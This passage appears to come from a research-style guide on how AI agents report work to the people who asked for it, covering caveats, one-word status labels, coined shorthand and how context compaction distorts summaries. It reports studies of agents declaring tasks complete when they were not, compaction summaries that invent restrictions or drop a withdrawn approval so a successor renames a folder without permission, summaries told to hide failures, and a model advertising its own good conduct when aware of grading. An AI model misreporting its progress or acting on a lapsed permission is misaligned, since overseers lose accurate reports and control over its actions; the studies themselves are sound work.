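The remedy is to have people like the actual requesters label a sample of real replies, seeing only the requester context. Two tests can then show whether the model can replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator and accepts it if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops the requirement that the same people label everything, which makes it easier to use in a busy office. About 100 items were often enough for this test, and models passed it in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task. A hundred labels would be too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, though, since even 300 leave the corrected figure uncertain by more than ten percentage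 points.

The sample should look like the replies that the reader model will judge. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 92 on a balanced sample but only 67 on one with many difficult cases. To compare two agents, or one agent before and after a change to its instructions, people need to label replies from both sides, and the report should give sensitivity and specificity for each. Kappa alone can mislead when failures are rare, because it can drop sharply when nearly every item has the same label, even if the judges almost always agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason.

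Some of the rules also need checking in a new setting. A rule that identifies languages by their script can distinguish Chinese from English, but not French from English. The exemption for file paths makes sense only if the requester can open the files, which someone reading the reply on a phone may not be able to do. Word matching depends on how the code defines an identifier, so it may miss names that agents make up from ordinary words, such as "the second baseline".

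The reader model will also change. According to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, preview models are retired with at least two weeks' notice. After that, requests to the old model fail. A team that tracks failure rates over time should therefore keep its human-labelled replies and run them through the new model before comparing the new model's results with earlier ones.

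## Reading and writing caveats and one-word statuses

A caveat can use only familiar words and still be useless. Suppose the agent that moved the billing records had written, "About 0.4% of the records did not copy." A reader model would probably pass this sentence because the manager knows every word, but the manager still couldn't tell whether it was safe to switch over tonight.

Thin statements like this seem to be common. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. Readers with the agents' full records could answer 92.7% of them, but those with only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. When people sorted the information missing from the reports, the largest group was things the agents had mentioned without enough detail. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions when asked, so a requester who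 gets a thin caveat can often get the missing detail by asking for it.

### What a caveat has to state

A requester can act on a caveat that answers five questions:

1. What is affected?
2. How much of it, and out of how many?
3. How does the agent know?
4. What happens if the requester ignores it?
5. What does the requester have to decide?

Here is how the billing report did on its most important caveat.

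| Question | What the agent wrote | What the manager needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected? | "skip-nulls" | Customers with no country on file are missing from the new system |
| How much? | "~0.4% dropped" | About 9,600 of 2.4 million customers |
| How does the agent know? | "see notes §4" | Whether it counted the missing customers or estimated the number |
| What happens if the manager ignores it? | Nothing | The company will not bill these customers |
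| What is there to decide? | "OK to flip" | Whether to switch tonight without them or add them first |

0.4% of 2,400,000 customers is 9,600. The manager could have calculated this, but only after working out that the 0.4% referred to customers. Because "~0.4%" is rounded, it could mean anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, or 8,400 to 10,800 customers. The agent had the records and could have counted. If each of the 9,600 customers pays $30 a month, the company would fail to bill $288,000 every month. A manager may think of "0.4%" as a rounding error, but after reading "$288,000" would probably ask how long it would take to add the missing customers.

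Agents can easily leave out how they know something, because it looks like a technical detail. The agent described two unreliable tests as "pre-existing". It may have run the tests before changing anything and seen the same two fail, or it may have seen them fail afterwards and assumed that the cause was old. The manager can't tell whether they are relying on an observation or a guess. "Both also failed before I changed anything" would have told them that the agent had seen the earlier failures.

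Even with the better version, the manager learns only that the move didn't cause the failures. If one of the two failing tests checks that invoices add up correctly, nobody knows whether they do in the new system, even though the fault is older than the move.

An agent can follow good general advice on reporting and still miss all this. In a later experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents a list of what to include: the answer, what they did, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and definitions of unfamiliar names. The list didn't include the limits of the result.

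### Missing totals and unstated scope

Readers can't tell how serious "twelve payments failed" is without knowing whether the agent made 15 payments or two million. They also need to know what a percentage refers to. If the 0.4% in the billing report had referred to the last batch of, say, 100,000 records, it would have meant 400 customers instead of 9,600. Giving both the count and the total ("9,600 of 2.4 million") avoids both problems.

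"Tests pass" leaves out which tests ran and what they checked. It is true whether the agent ran all 500 tests or only three, and even if none of them touches what changed. Suppose an agent repairs the sign-up form on a shop's website, and the tests check only that the page loads. If the agent adds a few words and writes "All 40 tests pass, but none of them submits the form", the shop owner will know to try the form before telling customers about it.

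### What readers make of "likely" and "unlikely"

If an agent writes that the missing countries are "unlikely to affect billing", the manager has to guess how unlikely. People do this badly even when an official definition is available. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

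*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey of how the public reads these four terms, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper limit. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. An earlier study by Budescu with 223 volunteers, described by Fordham University, also found that people read the terms as less extreme than the scientists meant. Readers therefore take a strong warning, such as "very likely to fail", as less certain than the writer meant. They do the same with a strong reassurance, but that mistake is safer.

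The larger survey also tested whether it helped to put the number beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, 40% of people who saw the numbers understood the terms as the IPCC intended, compared with 27% of those who had the IPCC's table of definitions. Most people thus gave a different probability even with the right one in front of them. Budescu said some of them may have let their own views about the climate affect their estimates.

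*Lost in Translation?* suggests that a separate table helps so little because IPCC reports are long and readers struggle to keep track of definitions that don't match their own use of the words. An agent that explains its terms in a notes file makes this even harder for the requester, who may never open the file.

Budescu also described an attempt to fit the definitions to the readers. The researchers worked out new ranges from how Americans said they used the four phrases in daily life, then applied these ranges to the Australian and British responses. About 40% of the estimates were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Ordinary meanings seem to help about as much as numbers do, but an agent usually can't survey its readers, so a number is more practical. Often the agent doesn't need a probability because it can check. For example, it can find out whether customers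 without a country will get a bill by trying one.

Language models also seem to use these words differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities to such expressions than people do. A model might therefore call a 30% risk "unlikely" when its reader takes the word to mean 20%, which would make the warning sound too mild. A few models converted between words and numbers so inconsistently that they did no better than chance.

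A hedge doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unsure, either. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models hedged often, but their hedges didn't reliably match their actual certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several more studies. In one, models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a requester would most want them. Training may help. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matched models' hedges to their confidence using a scale based on the average probabilities that people attach to 35 common expressions.

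### Doubt alone does not help a reader decide

Readers respond to hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

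The researchers measured how well the models' confidence and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Very little of the useful information in the models' internal probabilities about which answers to trust reached the readers.

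In a second experiment, the models began their explanations by saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People had less confidence in answers marked "not sure" and more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, people were considerably better at estimating whether the model was right.

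However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the hedges matched the model's confidence. They could tell better which of the model's answers to doubt, but most of them didn't know the subject well enough to find the right one. A manager who reads "I'm not fully certain about the migration" is in much the same position. A warning should therefore come with its consequence and a choice that the reader is able to make, which is the reason for the last two of the five questions.

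The models tested were older ones (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) answering exam and trivia questions, so the size of the gaps may not apply to current agents. But a bare "not sure" from a current agent is probably still hard to act on.

### The Columbia slide

A caveat can also lose force because of where it appears, what it leaves the reader to infer, or the statements around it. All three happened at NASA in 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight, and engineers had to judge how much damage it had done. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

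The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints a slide from the engineers' briefing, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" described the choice of models the engineers had used to predict damage, but a manager could easily take the title to mean that the shuttle's protective tiles were safer than the calculations suggested.

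The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide. The real piece of foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, and the test pieces had a volume of 3 cubic inches. Readers had to divide the two volumes to see that the real piece was 640 times larger (later analysis put it at 400 times). The tests therefore provided very little evidence about this impact and almost no support for the reassuring title. Tufte proposed replacing it with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

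Agents make the same mistake when they put a warning after the go-ahead. Suppose an agent writes, "Yes, the newsletter is ready to send", and mentions three paragraphs later that the list includes 300 people who have unsubscribed. A requester who stops after the first sentence will send the newsletter to those people too. The condition belongs in the go-ahead: "You can send the newsletter once I have removed 300 people who unsubscribed. Shall I?"

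The engineers also never wrote on the slide that the shuttle might not survive its return. They used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for things as different as a detail of the calibration and damage that could kill everyone on board. They wrote that "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity", where "it" meant damage to the tiles. The Board thought it was easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that it was about a threat to life. A NASA manager would have known most of the words, so a search for unfamiliar words would have missed the main problem.

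An agent might similarly write, "I turned off the nightly backup to speed up the move." Someone who runs computer systems will see at once that a disk failure tonight could lose the day's orders, but the manager may not, and the sentence doesn't suggest turning the backup on again.

The third problem was the number of warnings. NASA's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, and NASA classed 4,222 of them as failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had waived 3,233 of these, so flights could continue although nobody could redesign the part. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. The list included the shuttle's heat protection, and a separate hazard report covered debris strikes, so the danger was on record. Foam had also come loose so often that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said these events had become "routine signals".

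An agent can write a short version of this list in one message: "Notes: two deprecation warnings, log format changed, 9,600 customers skipped, README updated." The layout gives the skipped customers the same weight as the log format change, and a reader who has learned that such notes are harmless will ignore all four.

The slide is a well-documented case of accurate information that failed to alert the people who needed it, but it did not cause the accident by itself. The Board also criticized managers who turned down the engineers' request for images of the damage, and an organization that made engineers prove there was danger instead of asking for proof of safety. The briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, and then became a three-minute item at the meeting of the managers in charge of the flight.

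### When a caveat can be short

If an agent answered five questions about every caveat, including every small doubt, the answers would bury the result. Readers would also gain little from the extra length, judging by the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues.

Agents should include fewer caveats and make those complete. A caveat needs a full explanation only if it could change what the requester does. For example, the missing customers could change the manager's decision to switch over tonight. Minor notes can go at the end or in a file. When the agent can't tell whether a caveat matters, it should include it, because leaving out an important caveat could do far more harm than making the manager read a needless sentence for a few seconds.

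A complete caveat can also be brief. The agent that repaired the shop's sign-up form could write: "I tested the form only on a laptop. Customers on phones may not be able to sign up, so please try it on one before you announce it." This caveat answers all five questions in 28 words and distracts little from the news that the form works.

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* includes a sample instruction to "keep disclaimers and caveats short". The model tends to give longer answers than earlier Opus models, and the instruction is meant for products in which people converse with it. Short caveats are reasonable there because the user can ask a follow-up question before acting. They are also fairly safe when a mistake is easy to undo. They are riskier when the person who gave an agent a task will read one message and then do something hard to reverse, such as replacing a billing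 system. The agent could shorten the caveat by leaving out the number, or by leaving out the consequence, as in "~0.4% dropped".

The same guide warns that Claude Opus 5 may take a request to report only serious bugs literally, and so report less. Anthropic recommends asking for all the bugs and filtering them in a separate step. A blanket request for short caveats might have a similar effect. A better model is the guide's advice to tell Claude to correct an earlier statement only when the error would change the user's "code, conclusions, or decisions". Applied to caveats, the same rule would remove the deprecation warnings but keep the caveat about the 9,600 customers.

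### The one-word status

An agent's shortest reports, such as "done", "blocked" and "tests passing", give a conclusion without caveats. They are useful only if the words are accurate and the reader understands them as intended. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents use such words accurately and, indirectly, what they mean by them. In one of their examples, an agent that was supposed to get a customer's internet connection to at least 200 megabits per second declared the job done at 27.5.

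They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service jobs in which an agent talks to a customer and changes settings or records. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act and has changed nothing yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task is not finished |
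| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

The researchers found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the system and reading the system's state. They did this before looking at the agent's label so that it could not influence their answer. The system's state doesn't show whether an agent still needs information, so they accepted either NEEDS_INFO or READY before the first change. A task counted as complete when it passed the benchmark's checks. In 20 telecom tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human.

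Eleven models ran all the telecom tasks. Seven used the labels in at least 93% of the messages that required one, and the other four used them in about 10% or fewer. The table gives the share of correct labels for five of the seven.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
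| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often or always wrapped their messages in a data format that the scoring program rejected, so these figures are based on the labels inside the wrapping. Under the strict rules, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero throughout.

GPT-5.5's status labels were almost always right before it acted, but only about one in nine was right once work was under way. Accuracy fell from 21.7% in the first fifth of this middle stage to 7.3% in the last. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest were premature claims of completion. READY means that the agent has changed nothing, so a supervisor who sees an outdated READY might cancel the job, believing the customer's account is untouched, and leave it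 half changed.

The final result doesn't reveal these errors. One GPT-5.5 agent completed its task even though both of its mid-task labels were wrong.

The newer models have the opposite weakness of being too cautious about calling a task finished. GPT-6 Astra's labels were all correct mid-task, but fewer than half were correct after completion. Claude Opus 5, which ran most of the tasks, scored 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% after completion. Every wrong label that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave after completion named an earlier stage.

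Some of these errors may be disagreements about what "completed" means. The scoring counted an agent's task as complete once it had passed the customer to a human. GPT-6 Astra used COMPLETED in none of 18 such cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight of 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models took the label to mean "issue resolved", which would explain the results, since a handoff doesn't resolve the customer's issue. On the other tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 42 opportunities to use COMPLETED before the customer had indicated that the problem was fixed and never did so, which many people would call good practice.

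A second set of tests suggests a different meaning. The researchers wrote 12 scheduling and customer support scenarios with fixed conversations, so they could ask for a label at any point. In one experiment, while a step of the task was still undone, they took away the tool the agent needed for it and assigned the step to another system. False claims of completion by nine models rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. The models apparently used the label to mean "my part is finished".

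Some software adds a third meaning. OpenHands, a program for running coding agents, marks a job as FINISHED when the model sends a message without a tool call. An agent that stops halfway to write a comment therefore gets the same status as one that has completed the job.

The scripted scenarios also showed that mid-task labels are hard to fix with instructions. Six of the seven models in the main test were 29 to 89 percentage points more accurate at the end of the task than earlier in it. They mostly failed by leaving out the label or by carrying on with the next action when they should have reported. Telling them the true stage did not generally close the gap, and a reminder at the end of the prompt added at most 9.3 points. Models that had to add a marker only to their final reply did so correctly 99% of the time, so the format itself was not the obstacle. Where models fail also depends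 on the setting. Claude Opus 5 was right in 98.8% of the scripted cases where the task was finished, far more often than in the simulated service jobs.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a progress label against the state of the system where possible, as the shop owner can by trying the form. Agents can also make the label less ambiguous by adding what has changed and who has to act next. "Records copied, waiting for you to approve the switch" is only nine words, and the manager would not mistake it for a finished job.

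## Tracing how working shorthand gets into the report

"R2" was a sensible name when the agent in the billing case first wrote it, because the agent needed a short way to tell apart two methods of undoing a migration in its notes. The name becomes a problem only when it reaches a manager who has never seen those notes.

### From the notes to the reply

The label "R2" could have reached the report this way. Early in the job, the agent writes in its notes file: "R1: reverse the changes one by one. R2: restore last night's backup (3 hours, loses today's orders)." It tests R2 and mentions it in several commands. When its context fills up, it writes itself a summary that includes "rollback: R2, tested", and the software deletes the earlier text. By evening, "R2" appears throughout the agent's context, but the warning about lost orders is only in the notes file, which the agent may not reopen.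 It writes "Rollback via R2" in the report, which doesn't tell the manager that this would erase the day's orders.

Jiang and colleagues traced each of the 198 coined labels in their study's failed replies by finding the first message in the agent's context that contained it.

| Where the label first appeared | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A file that the agent wrote | 48 | 24.2% |
| Project memory from an earlier session | 46 | 23.2% |
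| The text of another tool call | 11 | 5.6% |
| Anywhere else, including the reply itself | 93 | 47.0% |

The agents had therefore written down at least 53% of the labels before using them in a reply. Almost a quarter came from project memory, which holds the agent's own documents from earlier sessions. Someone who checked only the latest session would find the agent already using the label.

The search accepted a match on part of a label, so some labels may have been coined later than it suggests. A bigger limitation is that the search started from failures and worked backwards, so it didn't count names that agents wrote down but later explained or left out. There may be hundreds of these. The figures therefore show where the labels came from, but not how likely a name in the notes is to reach the requester.

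### More work, more failures

If working names build up during a job, replies after more work should fail more often, and broadly they do. The table counts tool-calling turns, which are messages where the agent calls one or more tools. The last column is recalculated to give each of the eight models equal weight.

| Tool-calling turns before the reply | Replies | Failed | Failed, models weighted equally |
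|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 48% | 50% |
| One or two | 174 | 40% | 42% |
| Three or more | 186 | 70% | 67% |

The recalculation matters because the models that worked longest also failed most. Claude Opus 5 typically took five turns before replying and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took four, while most of the others took one, so these two models account for a large share of the replies in the bottom row. Weighting the models equally shrinks the difference in failure rate between no turns and three or more by only about a quarter, so the mix of models isn't the main reason for it. All eight models failed more often after three or more turns than after one or two, but some of these comparisons use very few replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% failure rate after three or more turns comes from seven failures in 13 replies.

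Differences between the requests are harder to rule out as a cause. An agent can answer "What does this term mean?" without any tools, but "Run the comparison and tell me which method won" takes many steps and produces more results, settings and sources to mention. The extra failures could come from having more to report rather than from the length of the work. The failure rate also doesn't rise steadily with the length of the work. Replies without any tool call failed more often than those after one or two turns. An agent can still use names from the last session in a reply that required no new work.

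To show that long work causes unclear replies, researchers would need to hold the request and the results fixed. One agent could produce the results over 20 turns while another received them as a finished table. Both would then write to the requester.

### What compaction adds and loses

The two models that failed most also compacted most. Claude Opus 5 compacted about six times per collaboration and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about four times. Compaction may contribute to the failures, but it doesn't fully explain the coined labels, because two of the three models that never compacted still used them.

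| Model | Median turns before a reply | Compactions per collaboration | Median reply length | Failed replies with a coined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 2,645 characters | 65% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 | 0 | 2,232 characters | 31% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1 | 0 | 1,672 characters | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 2,552 characters | 0% |

Labels that an agent coins while working can reach its reply even without compaction. The more serious risk with compaction is that the summary changes the facts as well as the wording, and the agent later reports something false in clear English.

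Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for one kind of change, permissions and requirements that contradict the agent's record. Chu gave small open-weight models invented office jobs, such as merging duplicate customer records or publishing a report. Each job came with a ledger of what the agent could do freely, could do only with approval and could not do. Partway through, the model wrote a summary, the software deleted the history, and a fresh copy of the model carried on. The fresh copy saw only the summary and the general instructions, not the user's original request.

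A program flagged summaries that seemed to contradict the ledger, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read the flagged ones. On new tasks, both copies confirmed a false restriction in 1.2% of the readable summaries by Qwen3-8B (13 of 1,044) and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b (26 of 1,094). False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% for Qwen3-8B and 1.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

In one job, the ledger let the agent publish to "release-notes" without approval. The agent asked for permission to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because the ledger had no target by that name. In its summary, the agent turned this rejection of one badly named target into a general rule about publishing, telling its successor to "obtain explicit approval to publish the release notes".

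Chu then restored the job to the moment of compaction and ran the successor four times with each of several versions of the summary. The successor asked for confirmation every time with the original summary, and every time when neutral filler replaced the false sentences, but never when those sentences gave the true permission. Apparently the summary had both added a rule and lost the name of the target that the agent could use, so deleting the rule still left the agent without the name.

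Most of the false restrictions in the new tasks (59 of 76 in the two main sets) came after a rejected request like this one. In an earlier set of tasks, they more often seem to have started as guesses. For 46 of 64 restrictions there, the agent's reasoning had already linked the action with approval, for instance in "Before publishing, I might need approval". In the summary, that "might" could then become a requirement. The general instructions contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the request need approval, false restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%.

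False permissions can do more harm. In one job, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder but withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. When filler replaced the false sentence, the successor never renamed the folder. Across two sets of such cases, this edit cut unauthorized actions from 24 to seven in 120 runs, although Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results.

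The evidence that false restrictions change behaviour is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, removing them made no significant difference: 126 of 148 runs included a request for confirmation before the removal, and 119 did after. A follow-up found a small effect that depended heavily on a few tasks.

The rates are probably too low, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag. The two human readers who checked a sample also found more false statements than the Claude readers did. Even a low rate can matter on a long job. If each summary independently had a 2.4% chance of containing a false restriction, about 14% of jobs with six compactions would contain at least one. Larger models may behave differently, but Chu cites OpenAI's reports of a related problem in its own training runs. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one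 model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's.

Chu studied what successors did, not what they told people, but the same errors could easily end up in a report. "Publishing needs approval" contains no unfamiliar words, so a requester would have no reason to question it, and a reader model would not flag it. Only someone with the work record could find the mistake.

### What developers and users report

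Anthropic's documents describe dense writing in several places. Its guide to prompting Claude Fable 5 warns about arrow chains and references to thinking the reader hasn't seen, and includes sample instructions to avoid "hyphen-stacked compounds" and labels the model made up earlier. But the guide also notes that the model can write too much, explaining root causes at length and surveying options it won't pursue.

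Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that people who tried the model before release complained of dense, hard-to-follow writing and said it explained its ongoing work less readily. It also reports that the model's reasoning text (the working it writes before it acts or answers) was denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models. In a few training tasks, the model invented jargon during long runs. On a card puzzle, it began in ordinary English and ended in hyphenated strings of playing cards, arrows and skull emojis that included the German word "verdammt" ("damn").

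In online discussions, some users complained that Claude Opus 5's messages were so compressed and full of new terms that they couldn't follow them, while others complained that they had to search a page of text for a simple answer. These posts can't show how common the problem is, since people with nothing to complain about rarely post. Both complaints can be true of the same message, because a reply can report every detail without explaining any of them. That fits the measurements, in which Opus 5 wrote the longest replies of the eight models and had the most failures.

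Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, seems to write more plainly. Every, an online publication that had early access to it, found that the model's answers on editorial tasks read at a seventh-grade level, one grade below Fable 5's and two below GPT-5.6 Sol's. One reviewer wrote, "I can actually understand what it's saying."

A lower reading grade doesn't mean fewer information gaps, though. Reading-grade formulas usually depend on word and sentence length, so they would rate "Rollback via R2" as easy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest reading grade of these three models in Every's tests, yet Jiang and colleagues found fewer gaps in its replies than in any other model's they tested. Every's editorial tasks also differ from writing a report at the end of a long job, so its results can't show whether Fable 5.1 has stopped using coined labels.

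### Why the shorthand reaches the requester

There are at least four explanations, and they make different predictions.

Requests for brevity are the simplest explanation for unclear replies, but not a complete one. The agents in the study by Jiang and colleagues had no instruction about length or style, and about half of their replies still failed. Such requests could still make matters worse if agents obey them by compressing sentences when they should be leaving things out. Anthropic's guide warns against saving space with fragments, abbreviations and arrows, which suggests that its staff have seen this happen. An experiment could measure the effect by asking for the same reply with and without a request to be brief.

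Training that rewards short output, perhaps because every token costs money, does not seem to explain the shorthand. If it did, the shortest replies should be the worst. But the longest replies came from Claude Opus 5, which failed most, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed least. Qwen3.6 Plus wrote the shortest replies, and its failure rate was between theirs. Preference training, in which a model learns from choices between alternative answers, also tends to make replies longer, since people often choose the longer answer.

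Total token use doesn't support this explanation either, because plainer writing went with lower use in one comparison and higher use in another. In Every's workplace assistant, Fable 5.1 used less than half as many tokens as Opus 5 for comparable results, and Every found its writing plainer. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. A narrower version of the explanation is still possible. Training could encourage short names by favouring short notes and short reasoning, even while it favours long replies.

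The third explanation is that a model's reasoning style leaks into its replies. This fits Anthropic's finding of hyphens and arrows in both the reasoning and the replies of the same model. But Mythos 5 usually returned to ordinary English shortly before it called a tool or answered a person, even after reasoning illegibly. If leakage were the whole cause, a model with normal reasoning, or none, should also write clearly. Jiang and colleagues tested a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its reasoning switched off, and only 36% of its ordinary replies passed. This test was stricter than usual because the reader model had to accept each reply twice. Leakage may explain arrow chains, but models can also write unusable replies without any reasoning text.

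Jiang and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that the agent writes its reply from inside its working context and keeps using the words it finds there. The origins of the coined labels and the higher failure rate after three or more turns both support this explanation. It seems to predict that a model would do better if it wrote the reply in a new conversation. When Jiang and colleagues tried this at 256 points, the failure rate fell from 52% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

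This was a weak test because the new conversation still contained the full work record, including the names. In another version, the model was given only a list of its results, and 49% of replies failed, but the model had written that list in its working context and could have carried the labels over. The failures may depend on whether the names are in the text the model writes from, rather than on which conversation it writes in. A stronger test would replace every coined name in the record with a plain description before the model wrote its reply.

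The working context can't be the whole cause, because models respond to it differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6 Plus all had the same instruction to keep notes, typically took one turn before replying and never compacted their context. MiniMax used coined labels that the reader model couldn't interpret in ten of its 60 replies and Qwen in eight, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none. Since all three had the same opportunity to pass on their working names, the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

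Nobody outside the companies knows which part of the training matters, but Anthropic's system card shows that training can shape how a model presents its work. In some coding tasks, Anthropic trained a model using rewards based on another model's grades of its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the trained model's internal signals associated with awareness of being graded, it became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its reward also fell. The experiment used an earlier version of the model. All three habits add words to a report, so they don't directly explain shorthand.

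Shorthand could survive training if the grader reads the whole work record before it scores the reply. If a reply calls last night's backup "R2", the record explains the name, so the grader has no reason to mark the reply down. The model would then get no training signal that the name might confuse a reader. Developers could check this by grading the same replies twice, once with the work record and once with only what the requester has seen.

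## Testing whether people can act on a report

Suppose a developer rewrites the billing report in plain English, shows it to the manager and asks, "Is this clear?" If the manager says yes, the developer still doesn't know whether the manager understands that 9,600 customers will get no bill, because people often think they understand something when they don't.

### Feeling sure and being right

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people think they know how things like zippers and bicycles work until they have to explain them in detail, and then their confidence drops sharply. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which describes their work, also cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users given explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. According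 to research cited in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), even accurate science videos can lead learners to overestimate what they have understood.

Readers' ratings are weak evidence that they can act on a report. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. They rated their understanding and trust higher when they had the explanation, but they might have done so even if it had been persuasive and useless.

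*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured both confidence and accuracy. Its 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and an altered version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the altered question, first without seeing its explanation of its original answer and then after seeing it.

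| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people predict the model, but the gain was only two more correct predictions in a hundred, which could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, and the volunteers' comments suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also settled the altered question. When the alteration concerned something the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess, and some gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

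Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people also answered, a model agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Results from models can therefore greatly overstate how much a text helps people.

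### Four tests of understanding

A tester can ask the manager to do something that requires understanding. The table shows four ways to do this with the billing report.

| Test | What the manager does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | Explains the report in their own words | Misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about | Phrases repeated without understanding, such as "we can go back via R2" |
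| Comprehension questions | Answers questions such as "What would we lose by going back?" | Whether a particular fact got through | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Prediction | Says what the new system will do with a customer who has no country on file | Whether the manager can apply the report to a new case | Important facts that don't affect the chosen cases |
| Decision | Chooses to switch, wait or ask | Whether the report leads to the right action | A right choice made for the wrong reason |

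Restating is common in medicine, where it is called teach-back. A nurse might ask a patient to explain how they will take a new medicine, and go over it again if the patient gets it wrong. A requester can restate a report without a tester by writing back, "So if we switch tonight, 9,600 people won't get a bill?" Restating works best if the reader avoids the report's labels, since anyone can repeat "R2" without knowing what it means.

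The tester should write comprehension questions from the work record, because questions based on the report can't reveal what it left out. It also helps to try the questions on a few people who haven't read the report. If they do well, the answers are too easy to guess.

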